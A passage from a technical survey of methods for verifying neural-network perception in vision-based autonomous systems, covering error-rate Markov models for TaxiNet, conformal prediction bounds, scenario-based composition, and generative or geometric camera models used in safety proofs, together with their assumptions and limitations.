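Suppose, as an extreme case, that conditions stay the same throughout a run and the network repeats its mistakes. In 10.7% of runs, it reports "left" for every heading. In another 19.7%, it reports "left" when the aircraft points ahead and "ahead" when it points right. In the rest, it never reports "left" when the aircraft points ahead or right. Over many runs, these rates match the table's "left" column for both headings, and the other entries can match too. But now 10.7% of runs fail, all at the second step.

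In this case, the Markov chain predicts a failure rate of 3.3% after two steps, about a third of the true rate, and 50% after 20 steps, nearly five times the true rate. The confusion matrix is the same in both cases, so we can't use it to tell which one applies. Păsăreanu and colleagues explicitly assume that the distribution of images never changes and that the test images are independent samples from it.

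### Guards and confidence intervals

Păsăreanu and colleagues also add a run-time guard. They use 5,554 other images to learn conditions on the network's last hidden layers that accompany errors of more than 1 metre or 5 degrees. The guard rejects any image that meets one of these conditions, and the system takes another picture. After ten rejections in a row, the system enters a fail-safe state.

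The guard accepted 82.1% of the 11,108 images. On these, the network put the heading in the correct category 76% of the time, compared with 70% on all the images, and the share of rightward headings it reported as "left" fell from 10.7% to 4.8%. In the heading-only example, the new rates reduce the failure probability over 20 steps from 50% to about 22%. The full model also fails less often with the guard, and it almost never aborts.

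That last result also relies on independence. If each new picture independently has a 17.9% chance of rejection, the probability of ten rejections in a row is about 3 in 100 million. But the system takes the second picture a moment after the first, from almost the same place, so whatever made the guard reject the first is probably still there. The aircraft may therefore give up far more often than the model predicts.

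The rates are estimates from a limited number of images. The tool FACT converts the counts into a confidence interval for the failure probability of the whole system. It could handle only four steps within a two-hour limit, and only after Păsăreanu and colleagues treated every error absent from their data as impossible. For example, the network never reported "right" for the 2,101 images with a left heading, so they excluded this error, although the data are compatible with a rate of up to about 0.14%. In a three-step test, including such errors hardly changed the interval.

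A confidence interval accounts for having a limited number of images, but it doesn't correct for images that are unrepresentative of what the system will see in use. In her slides, Păsăreanu calls the method an average-case analysis and argues that a system should be safe at least in the average case.

### A bound that holds in 95% of runs

Conformal prediction uses measured errors to bound the next one, with almost no assumptions about how the errors arise. Suppose engineers record the largest perception error in each of 99 runs of a vehicle. The 95th smallest of these errors bounds the largest error in the next run with a probability of at least 95%.

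This holds because, if the new run comes from the same source as the others, its largest error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. With a probability of 95%, it takes one of the first 95 places and so doesn't exceed the 95th smallest of the recorded errors. For N runs and a permitted failure rate α, the bound is the recorded error at position (N + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, in the list sorted from smallest to largest. With fewer than 19 runs and a 95% target, this position is past the end of the list, and the method gives no finite bound.

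Each run contributes a single number, so errors within a run, including those on consecutive images, can depend on one another in any way. Using one number per run also avoids the gap in Li and colleagues' landing study, where nearly every estimate met the contract but the average landing still contained several violations.

However, a single bound for the whole run is often too loose, because it reflects the worst moment of a bad run and the proof has to allow that error at every step. Bounding each step separately is no better. To cover 90 steps with 95% confidence, each step needs a bound that holds with a probability of about 99.94%. Such a bound takes at least 1,799 runs to compute and ends up close to the largest error recorded.

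### Bounds that depend on the state

Perception errors often depend on where the vehicle is. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (Geng, Waite and colleagues, 2025) uses this to get tighter bounds. It divides the possible states into regions and records the largest error from each run in each region. Each region gets its own bound and its own share of the permitted 5%. If seven regions share the 5% equally and there are 1,500 runs, the bound for each region is the 1,491st smallest error, so at most nine recorded runs exceed it. The chance that a new run breaks any of the seven bounds is at most the sum of the shares, 5%.

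A search algorithm chooses the regions. It favours divisions that give small bounds in frequently visited states and in early steps, because early errors grow during the proof. The search uses different runs from those that set the final bounds, because the counting argument would fail if the same runs were used for both.

The proof then replaces the camera and the network with the true value plus any error within the region's bound. The tool Verisig uses an ordinary worst-case calculation to over-approximate the set of states the vehicle can reach at each step. The vehicle therefore stays inside the calculated sets whenever its errors stay within the bounds, which happens in at least 95% of runs.

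Geng and colleagues tested this on two simulated systems. The mountain car is a standard exercise in which a weak car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill. One network estimates its position from blurred pictures and another controls it for 90 steps. The racing car, at one-tenth scale, takes a corner using 21 laser beams, a network and a filter that combines readings over time. For each system, they recorded 4,000 runs and kept half of them for testing. The comparison is with a method that Matthew Cleaveland and colleagues published in 2024, which gives each time step its own bound. The table lists the version of each method with the smallest sets:

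| System | Bounds vary with | Total size of the sets | Test runs within the bounds | Hours to verify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain car | state (7 regions) | 4.36 | 95.2% | 256 |
| Mountain car | time | 5.51 | 94.2% | 48 |
| Racing car | state (9 regions) | 2.46 m² | 97.5% | 213 |
| Racing car | time | 2.47 m² | 94.6% | 196 |

For the mountain car, the sets shrank by about a fifth but took five times as long to compute, because a set that crosses a border between regions has to be followed separately on each side. With only two regions, the sets were much larger than with time-based bounds. For the racing car, the sets were almost the same size, and the proved distance to the wall rose only from 19.8 to 21.0 centimetres. The state-based bounds covered more test runs than the target required, which suggests they could be tightened. Most of the computing time for the racing car went into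 the controller, which always steers fully left or fully right, so the proof branches whenever the error could have either sign.

### What the 95% covers

The guarantee covers one new run from the same distribution as the calibration runs, so the starting points, light, network and controller must be the same or vary in the same way. The controller matters because it influences which states the vehicle visits and so which images the camera takes. An engineer who changes the controller has to record new runs, even if the network stays the same. With a property like the crosswind car's ψ, by contrast, the network's half of the proof doesn't depend on how often the car visits each state.

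The 95% is also an average over runs. If 4% of runs start close to a wall and perception fails in every one of them, the bounds can still hold in 95% of all runs. A vehicle that makes ten independent runs has about a 60% chance of staying within the bounds in all ten. A run that breaks a bound may not end in an accident, but the proof doesn't cover that run.

Geng and colleagues describe the blurred pictures as a test under distribution shift, since the network was trained on sharp ones. But the calibration runs contain the same blur. The guarantee therefore holds on images unlike the training data if engineers calibrate the bounds on such images, but it doesn't cover a shift that occurs after calibration.

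Higher probability targets require more calibration runs. A bound that fails in at most one run in a million requires at least 999,999, however simple the system is.

### Checking the guarantee in a new environment

Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, return to error rates but give each one an interval. In the TaxiNet data, 211 of 1,972 images with a right heading were reported as "left", so the interval for this rate would run from about 9% to 12%. Since an aircraft may move to several neighbouring cells depending on where it is within its own grid cell, their model permits all of these moves. A model checker then looks for the combination of rates and moves that makes the system least safe.

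The result contains one probability inside another, as in "with 95% confidence, at least 90% of runs are safe". The 90% refers to runs of the system, and the 95% refers to the data, because an unlucky sample can produce intervals that miss the true rates. Conformal prediction combines both kinds of chance in a single figure.

Two details weaken the guarantee in practice. The algorithm checks only the corners of each cell to find where the system can go next, so it may miss a move if the controller behaves differently in the middle. It also divides the permitted 5% chance of error among the possible estimates in each state but not among the states. The mountain car model has about 1,000 states, so the confidence that all the intervals are right at once seems to be well below 95%.

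Their main addition is a check before the system moves to a new environment. Engineers record runs there and, for each state, calculate how likely the new error rates are to lie within the old intervals. The calculation starts from the belief that all rates are equally likely and updates it with the new counts. Take a single error rate with an interval from 9% to 12%:

- If the network makes this error on 200 of 2,000 new images, the rate lies in the interval with a probability of over 90%.
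- If it does so on 20 of 200, the probability is only about a half, because there is less evidence.
- If it does so on 40 of 200, the probability is below 1%.

Peper and colleagues report that the check reliably distinguished familiar environments from changed ones, in a synthetic task and for the mountain car.

Their theorem requires the rates of every state to lie in their intervals at the same time. In practice, they take the median of the states' confidence values, because a few states with little data would otherwise make the overall confidence very low. The median is useful as a warning signal, but it doesn't support the theorem. A median of 95% is compatible with almost no confidence in nearly half the states, and these could be the dangerous ones. Even the lowest value would be too optimistic, since 100 states with 99% confidence each give a joint confidence of only about 37% if the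 estimates are independent.

The model also draws the environment afresh at every step, so it inherits the problem of errors that last.

### Splitting a mission into scenarios

Light is one cause of lasting errors that engineers can see and label, so Watson and colleagues build a separate error model for each condition. A scenario is a condition with a fixed duration, such as 20 steps in the dark. Its summary gives, for every starting state, the probability of failing during the scenario and of ending in each safe state.

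Summaries of scenarios can be combined without going back to their individual steps. Suppose a scenario that starts in state 1 fails with probability 0.2, ends in state 1 with probability 0.6 and ends in state 2 with probability 0.2. If it starts in state 2, it fails with probability 0.1. When two such scenarios run in a row from state 1, the probability of a failure is 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.34.

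The TaxiNet results show what the averages hide. Each mission lasts 40 steps, and with a probability of at least 90% the aircraft starts near the centre line and points ahead:

| First 20 steps | Last 20 steps | Highest failure probability |
|---|---|---|
| Bright | Bright | 3.0% |
| Bright | Dark | 32.3% |
| Dark | Bright | 36.8% |
| Dark | Dark | 55.1% |
| Mixed | Mixed | 30.7% |

The "mixed" row uses a single error model for all the images, as Păsăreanu and colleagues did, which is equivalent to choosing the lighting at random again at every step. The resulting 30.7% is ten times too high for a bright day and far too low for a dark one.

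If the order of the scenarios is unknown, the proof can use an invariant instead, which is a condition on the probability distribution of starting states. Each scenario that starts under this condition must fail with probability at most ε, and the runs that survive must meet the condition again at the end. Any sequence of k scenarios then fails with probability at most 1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ. This is the sequential rule with the invariant as the intermediate assertion. Ivanov and colleagues use entry regions for track segments in the same way, but without probabilities.

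Suppose state 2 in the example leads back to state 1 with probability 0.2 and to itself with probability 0.7. The condition "neither state has a probability above 0.7" is then an invariant. The worst starting distribution it permits gives ε = 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.17 (Watson and colleagues state 0.15, which is too low). The probability of at least one failure in two scenarios is then at most 31%, and the exact probability from that start is 30%.

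The bound approaches 100% as k grows unless ε is 0. For TaxiNet in bright light, ε can be 1%, which gives a bound of 9.6% for ten scenarios. For any mixture of bright and dark, ε is 30.6%, and the bound reaches 84% after five scenarios. In a model of a small racing car, the method proved a bound of 13% per segment on tracks of straights and right turns, but 74% once left turns were allowed. Watson and colleagues advise taking such figures "with a grain of salt" because the models are highly simplified, but they still consider the figures a useful guide to where a system needs work, such as left turns or driving in the dark.

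They assume that the measured rates are exact, and their racing car, unlike Ivanov and colleagues', is always given the type of segment it is on.

### Comparing the claims

| Method | What the probability covers | What the proof establishes | What voids it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error rates by state (Păsăreanu and colleagues) | A new, independent estimate at every step | The failure probability of a grid model, if the measured rates are exact | Different images, errors that last, or motion that doesn't fit the grid |
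| State-dependent conformal bounds (Geng and colleagues) | The calibration runs and one new run together | With a probability of at least 95%, the new run stays inside the calculated sets | A change in the environment, starting points, network or controller, or a wrong model of the vehicle |
| Interval rates with a check (Peper and colleagues) | Runs of the system, and separately the data behind the intervals | With a stated confidence, at least a stated share of runs is safe | Errors that last, or a change after the check |
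| Scenarios (Watson and colleagues) | A new, independent estimate at every step within one condition | A bound on failure for any order of the modelled scenarios | A condition without its own data, inexact rates, or errors that last within a scenario |

All four methods start from the errors of an existing network. Păsăreanu's slides suggest working in the other direction, using the system analysis to determine which error rates the system can tolerate. In the heading-only example, keeping the failure probability to at most 1% over 20 steps would require the network to report "left" for a right heading on no more than about one image in 600, if its other error rates stayed the same. Engineers can test this contract. To support it with 95% confidence, they would need about 1,800 independent images with a right heading and no errors of this kind. TaxiNet made 211 such errors on 1,972 images.

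## Can the camera be modelled so that the perception contract is proved?

Error rates and conformal bounds describe images engineers have already collected. A proof of conformance has to cover every image the camera could produce in each state. Astorga and colleagues noted that nobody has specified that set, and according to *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024), there is no established method for modelling it.

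Researchers therefore replace the camera with a function G that a verifier can analyse. G takes the true state x and a few extra numbers z, which stand for the environment, and returns an image. To prove conformance, the verifier then has to show that h(G(x, z)) lies in M(x) for every x in R and every z in a chosen range. This is an ordinary verifier query, with a handful of inputs instead of thousands of pixels. Cai, Fan and Bak (2024), in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*, give the example of a car 5 metres ahead. The images that one particular G can produce for that distance form a precisely defined set.

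A proof about the camera model G also holds for the real camera if G can produce every image that the camera can produce in the same state. This coverage condition replaces conformance as the assumption that nobody has proved.

### Joining an image generator to the controller

Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, used a trained network as G. Their aircraft has the same task as TaxiNet, but its network reads grey images of only 8 by 16 pixels. The network estimates the distance p from the centre line in metres and the heading error θ in degrees, and the steering angle is −0.74p − 0.44θ. The method has five steps:

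1. Record 10,000 images in a flight simulator, at random positions and headings on a 200-metre stretch of runway.
2. Train a conditional generative adversarial network (cGAN). One half, the generator, draws an image for a given state, and the other half tries to tell drawn images from recorded ones. The generator also takes two random numbers, which are meant to cover differences such as where the dashes of the centre line fall.
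3. Train a simpler generator, with four hidden layers of 256 ReLU neurons, to imitate the first one, because most verifiers accept only simple networks.
4. Feed the generator's image into the controller. The joined network has four inputs (p, θ and the two random numbers).
5. Divide the states into 16,384 cells. For each cell, a verifier bounds the steering angle, and the equations of motion then show which cells the aircraft can reach next.

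Katz and colleagues proved that the aircraft stays on the runway from any starting position on it if its heading error is reasonably small. The aircraft reaches a small region near the centre within 16 seconds, and stays there, if its initial heading is within 10 degrees of the line. The result was inconclusive for cells near the edge where the aircraft points outwards.

The proof doesn't cover every image the generator can produce. The two random numbers ran from −1 to 1 in training, but the images contained artefacts near the ends of that range, so Katz and colleagues limited both numbers to between −0.8 and 0.8. This leaves 64% of the combinations.

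### Reducing the error in longer proofs

Bounding the steering angle separately from the motion loses the relation between them. Suppose the aircraft is on the line, its heading error θ is between 0 and 10 degrees, and the estimates are perfect. The steering angle is then between −4.4 and 0 degrees. Over one second the heading changes by roughly the steering angle, so the new heading is about 0.56θ, between 0 and 5.6 degrees. A program that adds the two ranges gets −4.4 to 10 degrees, because it includes impossible combinations such as a 10-degree heading error with no steering.

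Cai and colleagues avoid this by analysing the generator, the controller and the motion as one function. They also join two or three time steps into a single large network, so that the analysis rounds its results to whole cells less often. For the taxiing aircraft, the region where it finally settles shrank from 661 cells to 240. Computing took 51 hours for one step at a time and 3,955 hours for two.

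Their second system is a car that must stop before it hits a stationary vehicle. The generator and controller use images of 32 by 32 pixels, and the distances and speeds are divided into 10,000 cells. Analysing one step at a time with 20 steps per second, they could not prove any cell safe, even with the obstacle 60 metres away and the car almost at rest. This is because the method counts a whole cell as reachable if the car could reach any part of it. A cell is 60 centimetres long, and a car at 0.3 metres per second moves only 1.5 centimetres in a step, but a car near the edge of one cell can cross into the next. The analysis therefore allows the car to cover all 60 metres in 100 steps, or five seconds.

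Joining three steps helped, and so did making the controller act less often:

| Control steps per second | Cells with a crash in simulation | Cells proved safe | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3,463 | 2,669 | 3,868 |
| 10 | 3,521 | 5,739 | 740 |
| 5 | 3,617 | 6,035 | 348 |

The slower controllers brake slightly worse but are much easier to verify. An engineer who chose among the three controllers by the size of the proved region would pick the one that brakes worst.

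The gains in precision come from removing the boundary between perception and control that a perception contract relies on. Engineers would have to repeat the whole analysis after retraining the network.

### What the extra inputs stand for

The braking proof also covers very little of its image generator's input distribution. Cai and colleagues list the generator's four random inputs as draws from a standard normal distribution, but they limit each to between −0.01 and 0.01 in the proof. A random draw puts all four in that range about four times in a billion. The excluded images might look almost the same as the included ones or very different. These inputs have no physical meaning, so facts about roads or weather can't be used to choose their range.

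Geng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems*, argue that engineers have to choose wide ranges for a generator's random inputs, so the verifier must consider far more images than the camera ever produces. Their generator has no random inputs and draws exactly one image for each state. They train it to match the recorded image most closely in the areas that affect the controller, which they find by covering one patch of an image at a time and measuring how much the controller's action changes. The training also penalises any difference between the controller's actions on the drawn image and on the recorded one.

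On a simulated braking car and three standard control exercises, this generator matched the simulator's camera better than a cGAN did, and the proved ranges for the safety margin were 1.9 to 69 times narrower. However, a generator that produces one image per state can't represent changes in lighting, so part of the gain comes from leaving out variation.

*Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* keeps the variation but gives each extra input a physical meaning, such as a lighting condition. The simulator records these conditions with each image, and the generator learns to produce the image from the state and the conditions. A range for z is then a range of physical conditions, so the operating domain of a proof can be stated in physical terms.

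The proof lets the conditions change freely at every step, which includes the case where they stay the same for the whole run. Persistent errors therefore don't weaken the guarantee, although they do weaken the Markov chain models. The drawback is that the proof must also cover light that flickers in the most harmful way.

The new generator reproduced images outside its training data better than cGANs with up to 130 times as many parameters. The paper also improves the verification procedure, which first searches for crashes by simulation and then combines forward and backward analysis. With Cai and colleagues' generator for grey images, the procedure settled every cell, including the 38% that had been undecided. With the new generator for colour images, it settled over 80%. The paper describes the colour system as previously unverified, but Cai and colleagues had reported results for colour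 images at 10 steps per second, so the claim probably refers to the faster controller.

### Drawing a runway by geometry

For simple scenes, engineers can build G by hand from the laws of optics. *NNLander-VeriF* (Santa Cruz and Shoukry, 2022) does this for an aircraft that lands by looking at the two edge lines of a runway. In a standard camera model, a point X metres to the side and Z metres ahead appears at a distance f·X/Z from the image's centre, where f is the focal length. A mark 20 metres to the side therefore appears twice as far from the centre at 500 metres as at 1,000 metres.

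A ReLU network can't compute this division exactly, because its output is piecewise linear. Santa Cruz and Shoukry avoid the division by changing coordinates. They describe the aircraft's state by the image positions of the two ends of a runway line, (a, b) and (c, d), and the number ad − bc. They state that these coordinates correspond one to one with the aircraft's states.

A pixel is lit if the line crosses one of its four edges. Suppose the line runs from (0, 0) to (4, 2), and the left edge of a pixel runs from (1, 0) to (1, 1). The two cross if both of these tests succeed:

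- **The ends of the line lie on opposite sides of the edge.** The test computes 1 − a = 1 and 1 − c = −3, which have opposite signs.
- **The ends of the edge lie on opposite sides of the line.** The corresponding formulas give −2 and 2, which also have opposite signs.

Two numbers u and v have opposite signs exactly when |u| + |v| − |u + v| is positive. Here this expression is 2 for the first test and 4 for the second. For an edge higher up, from (1, 3) to (1, 4), the second test gives u = 10 and v = 14, so the expression is 0 and the line misses the edge. Since |u| = ReLU(u) + ReLU(−u), a ReLU network with fixed weights can do the whole calculation, using 68 neurons per pixel for each line. Two lines and an image of 16 by 16 pixels need about 35,000 neurons, whereas the controller has 256 hidden neurons.

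Santa Cruz and Shoukry state that this network draws the same images as the camera model. That can't be exactly true, because a pixel in the camera model jumps from 0 to 1 as the line enters it, while a ReLU network's output is continuous. The formulas correctly identify the lit pixels, but a further step is needed to convert their values to 0 or 1.

The proof is divided like an assume-guarantee argument. The aircraft's equations determine how far the controller's command may vary within each of 4,096 regions without violating the requirement. A verifier checks that the drawing network and the controller together stay within that limit in each region. Each region took 76 seconds on average, and the controller passed. The requirement was modest, since the aircraft only had to avoid one unsafe region and the check looked 20 steps ahead, or two seconds of flight.

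The modelled image contains only two white lines on black, with no clouds, shadows, runway texture, lights or other aircraft. Santa Cruz and Shoukry list the lack of noise and the restriction to simple lines as limitations, and add that more pixels make the method slower.

### Adding the rest of the scene

Their follow-up, *Certified Vision-based State Estimation for Autonomous Landing Systems using Reachability Analysis* (Santa Cruz and Shoukry, 2023), addresses some of these omissions. It models a black-and-white image as the sum of the runway's pixels and the pixels of everything else. For each region of aircraft states, the geometric model shows which pixels the runway could light. A filter blanks all the others and checks whether the remaining pixels form a runway as it would appear from that region. If a separate trained network estimates a state outside the matching region, the system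 uses the region's centre instead.

They prove that the error of the final estimate is at most a fixed multiple of the region's size, assuming that nothing else in the scene looks like a runway and that no other object lights a pixel where the runway could appear from the aircraft's region. A person can judge these assumptions much more easily than the assumption that real images resemble the generator's images. But they only rule out extra pixels. The theorem also requires every runway pixel to be present, so it would not apply if paint were worn or a vehicle hid part of a line.

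Santa Cruz and Shoukry tested the filter on 1,320 images from a real camera that registers changes in brightness, pointed at a model runway 30 centimetres long. They report the estimation error for two of the images, and both errors were within the proved limit. The theorem requires the remaining pixels to match a runway exactly, but for these images Santa Cruz and Shoukry chose the region with the smallest mismatch.

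Other geometric methods cover richer scenes. *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (2025) divides a scene into objects, bounds how each object's pixels change as it moves, and layers the objects to get bounds on the whole image. The tests used simple simulated control tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart.

*Abstract Rendering* (2025) computes lower and upper bounds on every pixel for a continuous range of camera positions in a Gaussian splat scene, which represents a place as many soft coloured blobs fitted to photographs. The photographs let the scene include texture and clutter that would be hard to draw by hand, and the formula that turns blobs into pixels is known exactly. However, when the camera's position is uncertain, so is the order in which blobs hide one another, and allowing for every order makes the bounds too loose. The bounds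 cover only the scenes supplied, so new weather or a parked vehicle would need a new scene.

### Measuring the gap between modelled and real images

Katz and colleagues directly measured the coverage of two simplified generators. For each recorded image, a verifier searched for the closest image that the generator can draw for the same state, where changing a single pixel from black to white counts as a distance of 1. In the worst case for the generator they used, the runway's edge line was at a slightly wrong angle. The other generator had learned to draw mostly the gaps between the dashes of the centre line, and its worst image lacked large parts of a dash.

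A proof with the second generator would have been equally valid mathematically, and perhaps easier, because a generator that leaves out images gives the verifier less to check. The size of a proved region therefore means little without a measure of the generator's coverage.

The distances could also be used in the proof. If every real image lies within a distance r of some image that the generator can produce for the same state, then verifying the controller on all images within r of a generated one covers the real camera. Katz and colleagues suggest combining generated images with noise in future work. The verifier would then again need an input for every pixel, and r would still have to hold for images that nobody has recorded. Katz and colleagues measured their distances only on the training images.

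Geng and colleagues' comparison of actions offers an easier way to extend the proof to the real camera. If the controller's action on a real image never differed by more than δ from its action on the corresponding rendered image, widening every action range by δ would make the proof cover the real camera. The proof needs a bound on the largest difference over all the states it covers, but their training reduces the average difference over sampled states.

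The comparisons for the trained generators used only simulated images, so they measure how well a generator imitates a simulator but not how much the simulator differs from a real runway. Santa Cruz and Shoukry object that researchers have only tested learned models of perception on samples. Geng and colleagues, in their work on state-dependent error bounds, write that the validity of generative models as stand-ins for the real environment "remains in question". They also point out that geometric models miss effects such as reflected laser beams. Peper and colleagues consider detailed models of particular sensors, including landing cameras, too limited to generalise to real systems.

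*Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* cites some evidence from other researchers that failures found in learned models of an environment also occur in real systems. Engineers can test each such failure on the real vehicle, so a generator is useful for finding problems even if its coverage is poor. They cannot check a proof of safety in the same way, because whether it holds for the real vehicle also depends on images the generator cannot produce.
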